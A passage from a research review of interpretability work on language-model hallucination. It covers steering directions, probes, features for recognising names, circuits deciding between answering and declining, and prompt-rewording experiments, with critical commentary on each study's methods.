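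O'Neill and colleagues accept that artificial hallucinations may have inflated their scores, and they call for tests on natural ones. They argue that ContraTales is less vulnerable to this problem because its contradictions are logical. This is a fair point, but another model, o4-mini, also wrote those endings on request, and the probe's score there is the weakest of the three. On repetition, they present the result as a trade-off and argue that the smooth change in both rates shows that the direction is a real cause. The direction probably does have some causal effect, because the steered summaries were Gemma's own, so a quirk of GPT-4.1's style can't easily explain why they changed. But O'Neill and colleagues report no tests with random directions of the same size, so a push of +60 in many other directions might also have made the summaries unreliable. They mention ablating the direction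 as well as injecting it, but the only edit they describe is adding a scaled vector. Projecting the direction out would be a useful next step, because that removes the signal without pushing the model to an extreme.

### Detection without correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found directions that predict hallucination but do not correct it. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. The probes predicted hallucination only moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73, and in five of the seven models the probability of the answer was a better predictor. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, where the paper's text gives it as 0.157 but the results table implies 0.101. Probes have the advantage of working before the model has written anything.

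They tried adding and subtracting the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, at the probe's best layer and the last token of the prompt. They used three strengths each way. No wrong answer became right in any model at any strength.

The test was too narrow to be decisive. Steering at one layer and one token is weak compared with steering 48 heads at every token. Roy and colleagues also counted only correct answers as corrections. When a model doesn't know an answer, steering can't supply it and can at best make the model abstain, which this measure counts as a failure. The small models got up to 90% of the questions wrong, so many of their errors probably came from missing knowledge.

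A rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues report the same zero when the model picks its tokens partly at random, but sampling new answers to hundreds of failed questions would normally produce a few right ones even without steering. They don't report how often steering changed one wrong answer to another, so it isn't clear that steering had any effect on the output.

The experiments in *HACK* separate missing knowledge from failed recall. For one group of errors, the model had answered the question correctly six times out of six under a plain prompt, then got it wrong under a different one. For the other group, it had never answered correctly. Steering 48 attention heads in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a separate direction for each group, gave these results on TriviaQA:

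| Model | Corrected when the model knew the answer | Corrected when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18–21% | 5–7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13–17% | 5–7% |
| Mistral-7B | 14–19% | 6–7% |

So steering can recover some facts that a model knows but fails to recall, although roughly 79% to 87% of those errors remain. The gap between the columns is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence that the direction itself matters. An answer that changes with the wording of the prompt may be easy to change in other ways, so steering in a random direction might sometimes restore the correct answer too.

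The null result from Vankadaru and colleagues carries some weight because they compared their interventions with random neurons and unrelated directions. They changed selected neurons in medical models, and also steered the models along the difference of means and along the main axis of variation. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their scale and changing random ones shifted it by 0.008, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger steering didn't make correct answers more likely. They steered at only one layer, so their result doesn't rule out an effect from intervening at more layers.

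### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested the same direction for both detection and control. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the model's average activations for the real and invented cases gave a direction that separated the two groups perfectly. But adding that direction while the model was answering made it refuse less often and invent more.

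They then built directions from the model's output weights, which link activations to particular words. One pointed towards cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The", and it also separated real names from invented ones. Adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% on 100 invented items, with no refusals on 50 real questions. A third direction pointed towards words of refusal such as "cannot", and its cosine with the cautious direction was only 0.12, an angle of about 83°.

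Galeone and colleagues got better results by turning the cautious direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for names that sound invented and from 13% to 60% for invented names that sound plausible, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". These rates are rough because each group had only 30 questions. Only one of 55 questions about real things was wrongly refused. The exact angle may not matter, since every angle they tried on an earlier set of questions gave refusal rates between 80% and 90%.

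The method works by making the first word of the answer more cautious, so it doesn't have to involve a hallucination signal. The same steering produced refusals for invented names but left almost all the real answers alone, presumably because the model's recall of a real fact was strong enough to override it.

They also projected out the cautious direction. The model's most likely next token after the Norlandia question was still "Nor", the start of the country's name. They take this as evidence that the signal doesn't affect the output, but a model can begin with the name whether it then invents a capital or says there is no such country.

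The mismatch between detecting and steering seems to be common. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measures the distance between activations for positive and negative examples of each of 50 behaviours. It finds no meaningful relationship between that distance and how well steering produces the behaviour. So a high AUROC is a poor reason to expect that a direction will reduce hallucination.

### A persona that makes things up

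Persona vectors, developed by researchers at Anthropic in 2025, instead treat hallucination as a character trait, like being evil or flattering. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it further. The method uses five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, giving 200 answers in all. The vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over the others.

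Izawa and colleagues added the hallucination vector to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at every token of the reply to amplify the hallucination trait, and subtracted it to suppress the trait. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Steering changed the trait in the expected direction, but coherence fell as the steering got stronger, and it fell faster when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one.

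General ability, measured by MMLU exam questions, was a poor warning of this collapse. For the five traits tested other than hallucination, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. The loss was larger for hallucination. Perplexity didn't track the collapse reliably either. A steering study that reports only a multiple-choice score could therefore miss serious damage to the model's writing. The coherence score is hard to interpret for hallucination, though, because its definition includes the absence of hallucinations, so amplifying the trait should lower the score automatically.

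To limit the damage, Izawa and colleagues steered just three attention heads in each model instead of the residual stream. This gave the best balance between changing the trait and preserving coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. One of the exceptions was amplifying hallucination in Llama, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better.

The same three heads contributed most to all six traits, including humour and passion, so they seem to help the model play whatever role the prompt assigns. The vector comes from a model instructed to make things up, unlike a model that invents a drug company for a sincere user. Suppressing the vector under a prompt that asks for fabrication may mainly stop the model from following the prompt. A more relevant test would subtract the vector under an ordinary prompt and count wrong answers, correct answers and abstentions.

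### A web agent that invents buttons

The best repair rate for a probe direction comes from a narrow task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the model had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it wrote an action that wasn't on the list, often trying to type into a search box that didn't exist.

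A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of them and disrupted 7% of the valid actions. In 1,000 steps with 326 invented actions, that would fix about 277 of them and spoil about 47 of the 674 valid ones, leaving roughly 96 errors. Strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward layers fixed at most 8.9% of the errors.

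The task favours steering, because the right options are already in the prompt and the model only has to copy one. Clicking any listed link would also count as a valid action, even if it wasn't useful.

The direction's effect depended on the layout of the prompt. Steering lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues slightly changed how the list presented the actions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports a similar dependence for other behaviours, with an average steering effect that was large in three answer formats and zero in a fourth, which reversed the answers. A direction this sensitive to formatting is unlikely to be what makes a model invent facts such as a person's birthday.

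## Circuits for recognising a name and for declining to answer

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its answers, but doesn't show how the model computes that direction or how later layers normally use it. Researchers trace circuits to find out. For hallucination, they have mostly studied how a model recognises whether a name is familiar and how it determines whether to answer or decline, two steps that come before a fabricated answer.

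### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that track whether a model recognises a name. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the base version of Gemma 2 2B complete facts about each one, such as who directed a film. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They accept that some labels are wrong, since a model can correctly guess a fact about an unfamiliar name.

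They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of a name. To find a feature for unknown names, they used the score

separation = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

For known names, they swapped the two shares. They calculated the score separately for each of the four types of name and ranked each feature by its lowest score. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for two features.

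| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Feature A has the higher average, but it barely works for cities, so the method picks feature B. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

The most general features were in the middle layers. The top feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often.

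### From recognition to refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model but tested their effects in the chat version, which declines some questions about unknown names. They asked it 100 such questions and added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every time, for all four types of name. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it normally declines to discuss.

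They also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This edit applies the projecting-out test from the previous section at every layer and token, so it gives better evidence than steering does that the model depends on the direction.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads copy facts about it from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Two of the later heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-name direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to decline and less likely to retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker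 in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

Recognition has less influence on how the model describes its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still favoured "Yes". Adding the unknown-name direction to known names made "Yes" less likely, but the effects in this test were small.

### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

The vectors that Ferrando and colleagues added were about twice as long as the activations themselves. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the features also affect abstention at their normal values. Repeating the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name. A high but natural value raised abstention by 1.5 points, which could be chance, and the extreme value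 that the original steering reaches raised it by 12 points.

Che and Li also swapped feature values between matched questions. Gemma declined 41 more of the 148 questions about unknown names than of the matched questions about known names. If a feature causes this gap, copying its value from an unknown-name question into the matched known-name question should make the model decline more often, and copying the other way should make it decline less often. Che and Li ran the same test on difference-of-means directions for unknown and known names. The table shows how much of the gap each swap produced or removed.

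| What they swapped | Gap produced in known-name questions | Gap removed from unknown-name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, difference of means | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference of means | 89% | 7% |

For the two published features, these percentages are two to eight answers out of 148, and none of the four effects is clearly different from zero. The difference-of-means directions have larger effects, but the two models show opposite patterns. In Llama, inserting the unknown-name value is almost enough to make the model decline, but resetting it hardly stops the model from declining. The most natural explanation is that Llama has other copies of the information. In Gemma, resetting the direction has a larger effect than inserting it.

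These results don't contradict the weight-editing experiment, because Che and Li changed the activations at only one layer and token. This limit made a large difference when they tested another direction, which controls refusals of instructions. Resetting it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45. Familiarity probably does affect whether Gemma declines to answer, but through many features and tokens rather than mainly through one published feature.

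Galeone and colleagues got a similar result with a different feature in the same model. The feature was active on 88% of invented names and on none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 didn't change how often Gemma refused.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to decline

Ferrando and colleagues linked individual features to refusal but didn't map most of the steps in between. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in a companion paper:

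1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward networks using features that people can interpret. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt through a replacement model that uses these features. Keep the original attention patterns, and add error terms wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token. Remove the weak links to leave an attribution graph.
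4. Turn groups of features up or down in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku on a name it didn't recognise by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model wrote "Pickleball" when they gave it a plain sentence to complete, but when they put it as a user's question, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

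The graph for the apology has two competing paths. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, while what Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features push it to decline. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on almost any user's question, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency.

When they asked about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activated more general "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The made-up numbers below show how the inputs to a "can't answer" feature might add up, assuming the model declines whenever the total is positive.

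| Name | From any user's question | From an unfamiliar name | From known-name features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | +3 | +2 | 0 | +5 |
| Michael Jordan | +3 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Andrej Karpathy | +3 | 0 | −4 | −1 |

The last row shows a real hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name and suppressed its tendency to decline, although it couldn't recall a paper he had written. When the team asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of its members, the known-answer features stayed inactive and the model declined.

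The interventions mostly support this account. Activating the known-answer features made the model name apparently random sports for Batkin, including chess, and invent a paper for Batson. Inhibiting the same features made the model start to express doubt about Jordan's sport, and strong inhibition made it decline to answer the question about Karpathy.

However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, a difficulty that Che and Li later documented in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

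They report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the published findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose their examples from the successes, so the Karpathy case shows one way a hallucination can happen, but not what share of hallucinations happen that way. Cheang and colleagues found that the errors hardest to detect are mostly about well-known people, which fits this account, though they studied different models and didn't look for these features.

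### Is declining always the default?

Kazei found the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, which seems to answer unless something in the question makes it decline. The model answered 402 of 784 questions wrongly and declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Kazei searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features and found several linked to refusals, including one for the word "As", which begins Qwen's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff", but none comparable for fabricated answers. This is only weak evidence that the model has no signal for fabrication, because the autoencoder reproduces only about half of the variation in these activations and comes from the base model.

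Steering supports the idea that Qwen has a signal for declining. Kazei pushed the activations away from refusal on 30 questions that the model had declined, and the model then answered 77% of them wrongly. The same push left 93% of its correct answers intact. On this view, Qwen fabricates an answer when its usual answering process runs without a fact to use.

The default probably depends on post-training. Llama 3.2 3B, which Kazei groups with Claude and Gemma, declined 97.5% of the recent-event questions it did not answer correctly. A model can also decline because of the role it is playing. According to an analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of tracing research, Claude is more likely to say "I don't know" when role-playing as a child, even to questions it can otherwise answer.

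### Where recognition starts

Known-name features must get their information from earlier layers. The forum post *Localising recognition* traces a simple version of this in GPT-2 Small, an old, very small model. One neuron in the first layer is active on familiar two-word phrases such as "George Bush" and "Air Force", and it gets much of its input from a single attention head. At the second word of a known phrase, the head attends almost entirely to the first word. With an unknown phrase such as "Shark car", the head spreads its attention over about five tokens, and its contribution to the neuron becomes negative.

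This mechanism should make mistakes, because two words can match by accident. A search for matching pairs returns real names such as "Tom Brady" and "Chicago Tribune", but also accidental matches such as "Samsung Davis" and "Pope Anna". The original test set had only ten phrases, and the post doesn't measure what share of the matching pairs are real. Still, if larger models make the same kind of accidental match, they could sometimes misclassify an invented name as a known one.

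In larger models, some neurons seem to respond to one particular person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such "entity cells" by running varied prompts about 200 popular names. They scored each neuron by

stability = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

after adjusting for its activity on unrelated prompts. A neuron with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 18, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 6. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names.

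Reversing the sign of the neuron for Barack Obama and tripling its strength cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. The researchers found similarly selective effects for 131 of the 200 names. They also replaced names with "X", gave that token an average name's activation, and switched on one person's neuron. On 109 questions the model could answer given the real name, the start of a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time. Switching on the wrong neuron reduced this to 2%. The 63% is probably somewhat optimistic because they chose the strength separately for each name.

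The same neuron usually ranked first when Yona and colleagues misspelled Obama's name, and they had similar results with acronyms and with translations of "Paris". The effects were weaker in the other six models. The experiments measured recall rather than abstention, so they don't show whether a chat model that lost access to a name this way would decline to answer or make something up.

### Recognition across languages

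In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether signals of this kind carry over between languages. One of their datasets pairs true-premise questions with false-premise ones in eight languages, such as when OpenAI released ChatGPT and when Google did. They trained a linear probe on each language and tested it on the others.

Probes transferred best in the middle or upper-middle layers. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on English questions was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer. Much of the drop in accuracy came from a consistent difference between the languages' activations. Fitting a linear map from one language's activations to the other's recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining the probe.

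Xiao and colleagues also found that models did better on false-premise questions after a hint that the premise might be false. In Vietnamese, the score of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 20% to 44%. They suggest that the models detect false premises but don't make enough use of that information when they answer. The comparison included only false-premise questions, so part of the gain may come from the models becoming more likely to reject any premise.

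### The margin between answering and declining

A model can have a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this happens in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three kinds of question: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and questions that require facts from several documents, one of which may be missing. Only some of these questions depend on recognising a name.

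They looked at the model's scores for the first token of its reply. One set of tokens begins phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens count as answering. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

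The residual stream is a sum, so the margin is one too. Let cₖ be the output of component k, which is either an attention head or a feed-forward network. Let d be the difference between the output weights for the two leading tokens. Then

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K, where vₖ = d · cₖ

and κ collects what doesn't come from any of these components. The split treats the model's final normalisation as fixed. A positive vₖ pushes towards answering and a negative one towards declining.

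In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question. Scores become probabilities through an exponential, so the best answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the best abstaining one. The components might have added up as follows, with a made-up split that assumes κ is zero:

| Part of the model | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | +3.00 | +3.00 |
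| Middle layers | +5.00 | +8.00 |
| Last layers | −4.75 | +3.25 |

The last layers push towards declining here, but their contribution would have had to be more negative than −8 to change the decision. Nguyen and colleagues found that, across the models, contributions towards answering generally built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer an unanswerable question or decline it. The total then fell sharply when the model declined, but kept rising for a while when it answered.

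Across the ten models and three kinds of question, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Some of the early build-up may instead reflect a general preference for common words, since words such as "The" are common at the start of any reply. The split also counts only what each component adds directly to the output. If a feature in a middle layer detects an unfamiliar name and activates an abstaining head near the end, the split attributes the effect to the head. Late contributions towards declining are therefore compatible with early recognition of the kind that Ferrando and colleagues found.

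### Finding the components that matter

To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) to every attention head and feed-forward network. They left the model's weights alone and trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice from the same point, once with a pressure that opens gates and once with a pressure that closes them. A component belongs to the circuit if its gate resists:

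- If the gate stays open under pressure to close, they call the component commitment-promoting.
- If the gate stays closed under pressure to open, they call it abstention-promoting.

The circuit contained between 2% and 12% of the components, with a median of 5.2%. The commitment-promoting parts tended to come earlier. The first 60% to 70% of each model contained more than twice as many commitment-promoting parts as abstention-promoting parts.

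These names can mislead, because a gate responds to the difference between the two kinds of question. Consider two made-up heads:

| Head | Average contribution, answerable | Average contribution, unanswerable | Gate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −2 | Open | Commitment-promoting |
| Q | −2 | −1 | Closed | Abstention-promoting |

Head P pushes the model to decline exactly when it should, yet the method labels it commitment-promoting. Head Q pushes towards declining mainly on questions the model could answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect this difference in when the heads push towards declining, rather than the sign of a component's contribution.

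This probably explains a result that they call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often. 31.7% of decisions changed from declining to answering, and only 3.4% changed the other way. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. If the commitment-promoting components include heads like P, removing them would have this effect. Removing the abstention-promoting components also made the models answer more often, but hardly changed the AUROC.

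### Turning the parts up

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified the two groups. The table shows the results for factors of up to three.

| Parts amplified | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The effects were nearly symmetrical, with each group cutting one kind of error by about a third and increasing the other. The groups differed only at extreme strengths. Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts by a factor of ten or more nearly eliminated needless abstention, but amplifying the abstention-promoting parts left the rate of unsupported answers largely unchanged, even at a factor of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting parts are too weak to guarantee that a model declines.

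The extreme results are poor evidence for this, because a component amplified 1,000 times outweighs almost everything else in the residual stream, including most of what the model has computed about the question. Threefold amplification is closer to normal operation, and at that level the abstention-promoting parts seem about as effective as the others. The running totals are better evidence that correction often comes too late or is too small, because they don't depend on the labels or on amplification.

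These error rates are also based on the sign of the margin rather than on complete replies. The two measures agree almost perfectly in the unmodified model but may disagree after an intervention. When Kazei steered Qwen until nearly all its wrong answers began with a refusal phrase, only about a third became real refusals, and in the rest Qwen went on to answer. Writing the opening words for the model had the same effect.

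### A classifier built on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide, from the separate contribution of each component in the circuit, when a model should decline to answer. The table shows the network's results, averaged over the ten models and three kinds of question.

| Rule for declining | Correct decisions | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
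|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below zero | 69.2% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Classifier on the circuit | 81.4% | 12.7% | about 24.5% |

The last figure isn't in the paper but follows from the other two if half the questions are unanswerable, which is consistent with the figures in the first row. The 12.2-point improvement therefore comes mostly from answering questions that the model used to decline needlessly. Unsupported answers fell by only about five points. A stricter cut-off would reduce them further but also cause more needless refusals.

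The choice of components matters. A network of the same size trained on random components outside the circuit decided correctly 69.4% of the time, no better than the margin alone. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full activations, reached 79.2%, so using the circuit added only about two points. Plain logistic regression on the circuit's contributions achieved most of the gain over the margin, 10.6 points. On two datasets it wasn't trained on, the classifier beat the margin for every model, by 6.9 points on average.

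### What the circuits leave out

Both accounts concern whether a model answers, rather than which answer it gives. The recognition circuit can explain why Haiku didn't decline the question about Karpathy, but not why it named that paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that, once committed to answering, the model made a plausible guess from information it had learned about his field, but they don't trace that step. Likewise, activating the known-answer features for Batkin makes the model name a sport but doesn't determine which one.

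The circuits also explain little about why a model misstates a fact it knows. A model that knows the capital of Australia but writes Sydney in a travel plan has recognised the name correctly and is right to try to answer. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a separate signal of such errors in an older Gemma model, using only questions the model had tried to answer. The best feature was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as the unknown cause of a fire. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but they didn't test whether it causes the errors.

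Che and Li ran a more direct test, asking Gemma the same questions with either a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", or a rarer name for the same thing, "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and made the known-name feature more active. Copying the whole activation from the common name into the question with the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the copied activation contained the information needed to recall the fact. Copying only the value of the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

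## Experiments that join input search with internal signals

Che and Li's two names for one game give a matched pair of prompts that ask the same thing, one of which the model answers better. Input search can produce many such pairs, which researchers can use to find or test a direction. They can also start with a direction and search for prompts that score highly on it. No published experiment appears to have done either in full for hallucination with text prompts, though several come close.

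### One question in two wordings

Suppose a search has found n questions that a model answers correctly in one wording, x, and wrongly in an equivalent wording, x′. If h(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt, the average difference gives a candidate direction:

d = (1/n) × Σ [h(x′ᵢ) − h(xᵢ)]

The pairs can also be used to test a direction w that was found without them. The test measures the fraction of pairs in which w · h(x′) is greater than w · h(x). This fraction should be about 50% for a direction unrelated to the errors.

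Both wordings are about the same fact, so a direction that tracks only the question's subject or the rarity of a name should give them similar scores. But the wordings differ in style, and SECA's successful prompts tend to be longer than the originals. The made-up activations below show how these differences can mislead.

| Wording | Model's answer | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | 12 | (1, 1) |
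| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 8 | (3, 5) |
| Which number, when somebody doubles it, results in 24? | 12 | (1, 5) |

The first two rows give the direction (2, 4). Most of that comes from the second number, which may only reflect wordy phrasing, since it is just as high in the third row, where the model answers correctly. Subtracting the third row from the second removes the effect of style and leaves (2, 0). Each rewording that causes a wrong answer should therefore be paired with an equally elaborate one from the same search that the model answers correctly.

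Like the rewording searches, this method leaves out fabricated answers. At best, it would isolate what goes wrong when a model misreads a question or fails to recall a fact it knows.

Existing attacks also supply few usable pairs. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure activations, but they always had the model pick its most likely token, so a change in the answer must come from the wording rather than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, their SECA success rates on the three datasets are consistent with a total of 43 successful attacks. If 56% of those were abstentions, the average for their open models, only about 19 pairs contain a wrong answer. Nineteen pairs are far too few to fit a probe with 4,096 weights, though they might be enough for a rough test of an existing direction.

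Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested probes on altered true and false statements, but they made the alterations by fixed rules instead of searching for ones that cause errors. They added typos, reordered the words, negated the statements or translated them into French and Spanish, then used ten models to train and test probes on each altered set. On one set of simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 before any alteration. The scores fell as the model gave the wording a lower probability, and the same happened on three other datasets.

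The decline also appeared when Haller and colleagues kept only exam questions that the model had answered correctly. They conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar phrasing. But they read activations only at the final token, so the information may instead have moved to other tokens. Either way, a probe's score can change because a sentence is odd, even if the model can answer correctly. Adversarial rewordings are often odd, so the harmless inputs paired with them need to be about as improbable as the ones that cause failures.

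### Altered images in place of reworded questions

The closest thing to a full experiment with matched pairs uses images. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe images and often mention objects that aren't there. Its method, CIPHER, starts with 5,000 photographs and correct captions. GPT-3.5 adds plausible but wrong objects to each caption. An image generator then adds noise to the photograph and redraws it to match the wrong caption, for example by adding a bunch of grapes. The method makes five altered versions of each photograph, for a total of 25,000 images.

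The model processes the original caption with the real photograph and again with the altered versions. Subtracting the activations gives one difference vector per photograph. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. CIPHER projects all of these directions out of the model's activations while it describes a new image.

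The table shows the share of sentences that mention an object missing from the image, on 500 test photographs. The middle column gives the results for Nullu, an earlier method that gets its directions by altering the captions instead of the images.

| Model | No change | Directions from altered captions | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 13.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.1% | 21.4% | 18.5% |
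| mPLUG-Owl2 | 20.3% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

The first column uses the same way of choosing tokens as CIPHER, so it is a fairer baseline than the slightly higher figures that Dastmalchi and colleagues emphasise. The reduction is still about a third or more. It doesn't seem to come from vaguer descriptions, because a judge model rated the new ones as more detailed on a separate set of images. The errors are in text the models generated themselves, so the result is stronger evidence of a causal role than a high probe score on supplied captions would be.

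The best results, though, came from removing 8 directions in LLaVA, 32 in mPLUG-Owl2 and 64 in MiniGPT-4 for just one kind of hallucination, so they aren't evidence for a single direction. It is also unclear what all these directions represent, because redrawing a photograph leaves traces of the image generator, which a difference vector would include. Redrawing each photograph with its correct caption would show how much of the difference comes from the redrawing alone.

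CIPHER also doesn't search for failures. It supplies the caption and doesn't check whether an altered image would make the model hallucinate. The pairs therefore contrast a caption that fits the image with one that doesn't, rather than a right answer with a wrong one.

### Mechanisms read from the prompt

The search in *Dive into Ambiguity* doesn't use the target model's activations, although the paper combines it with what it calls mechanism labelling, a name that suggests a link to the model's internals. The search is based on A*, a classic method for finding short paths, which ranks each option by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Here each option is a rewording, and its score can combine how much the text has changed, how far its meaning is from a group of paraphrases, and how close the model's answer is to a chosen wrong one. A separate text encoder measures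 these distances in meaning.

The test set has 128 common-sense questions. Within 20 attempts, GPT-4.1 answered 18.0% of them wrongly when the search was guided by a random reference point, and 27.3% when it was guided by closeness to the wrong answer. The rate reached 39.8% when the software switched to more aggressive rewriting as the candidates became alike. It was 41.4% when the software used the most aggressive rewriting throughout, which took about 15% more calls to language models. For GPT-4.1, aggressive rewriting therefore seems to matter more than when the software switches to it.

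The rewriting step is meant to make prompts ambiguous and indirect while preserving their intent, and another step repairs prompts whose meaning has drifted. But an ambiguous question may still have a second reasonable answer, so these prompts would need a stricter equivalence check before being used as matched pairs.

A language model labels the successful prompts by naming the tricks in them, such as "presupposition" or "overelaboration". Other labels come from simple measurements of the text, such as its length or share of digits, with cut-offs chosen to agree with the language model's judgements. All the labels describe the prompt, so they can't show what happens inside the model that answers it.

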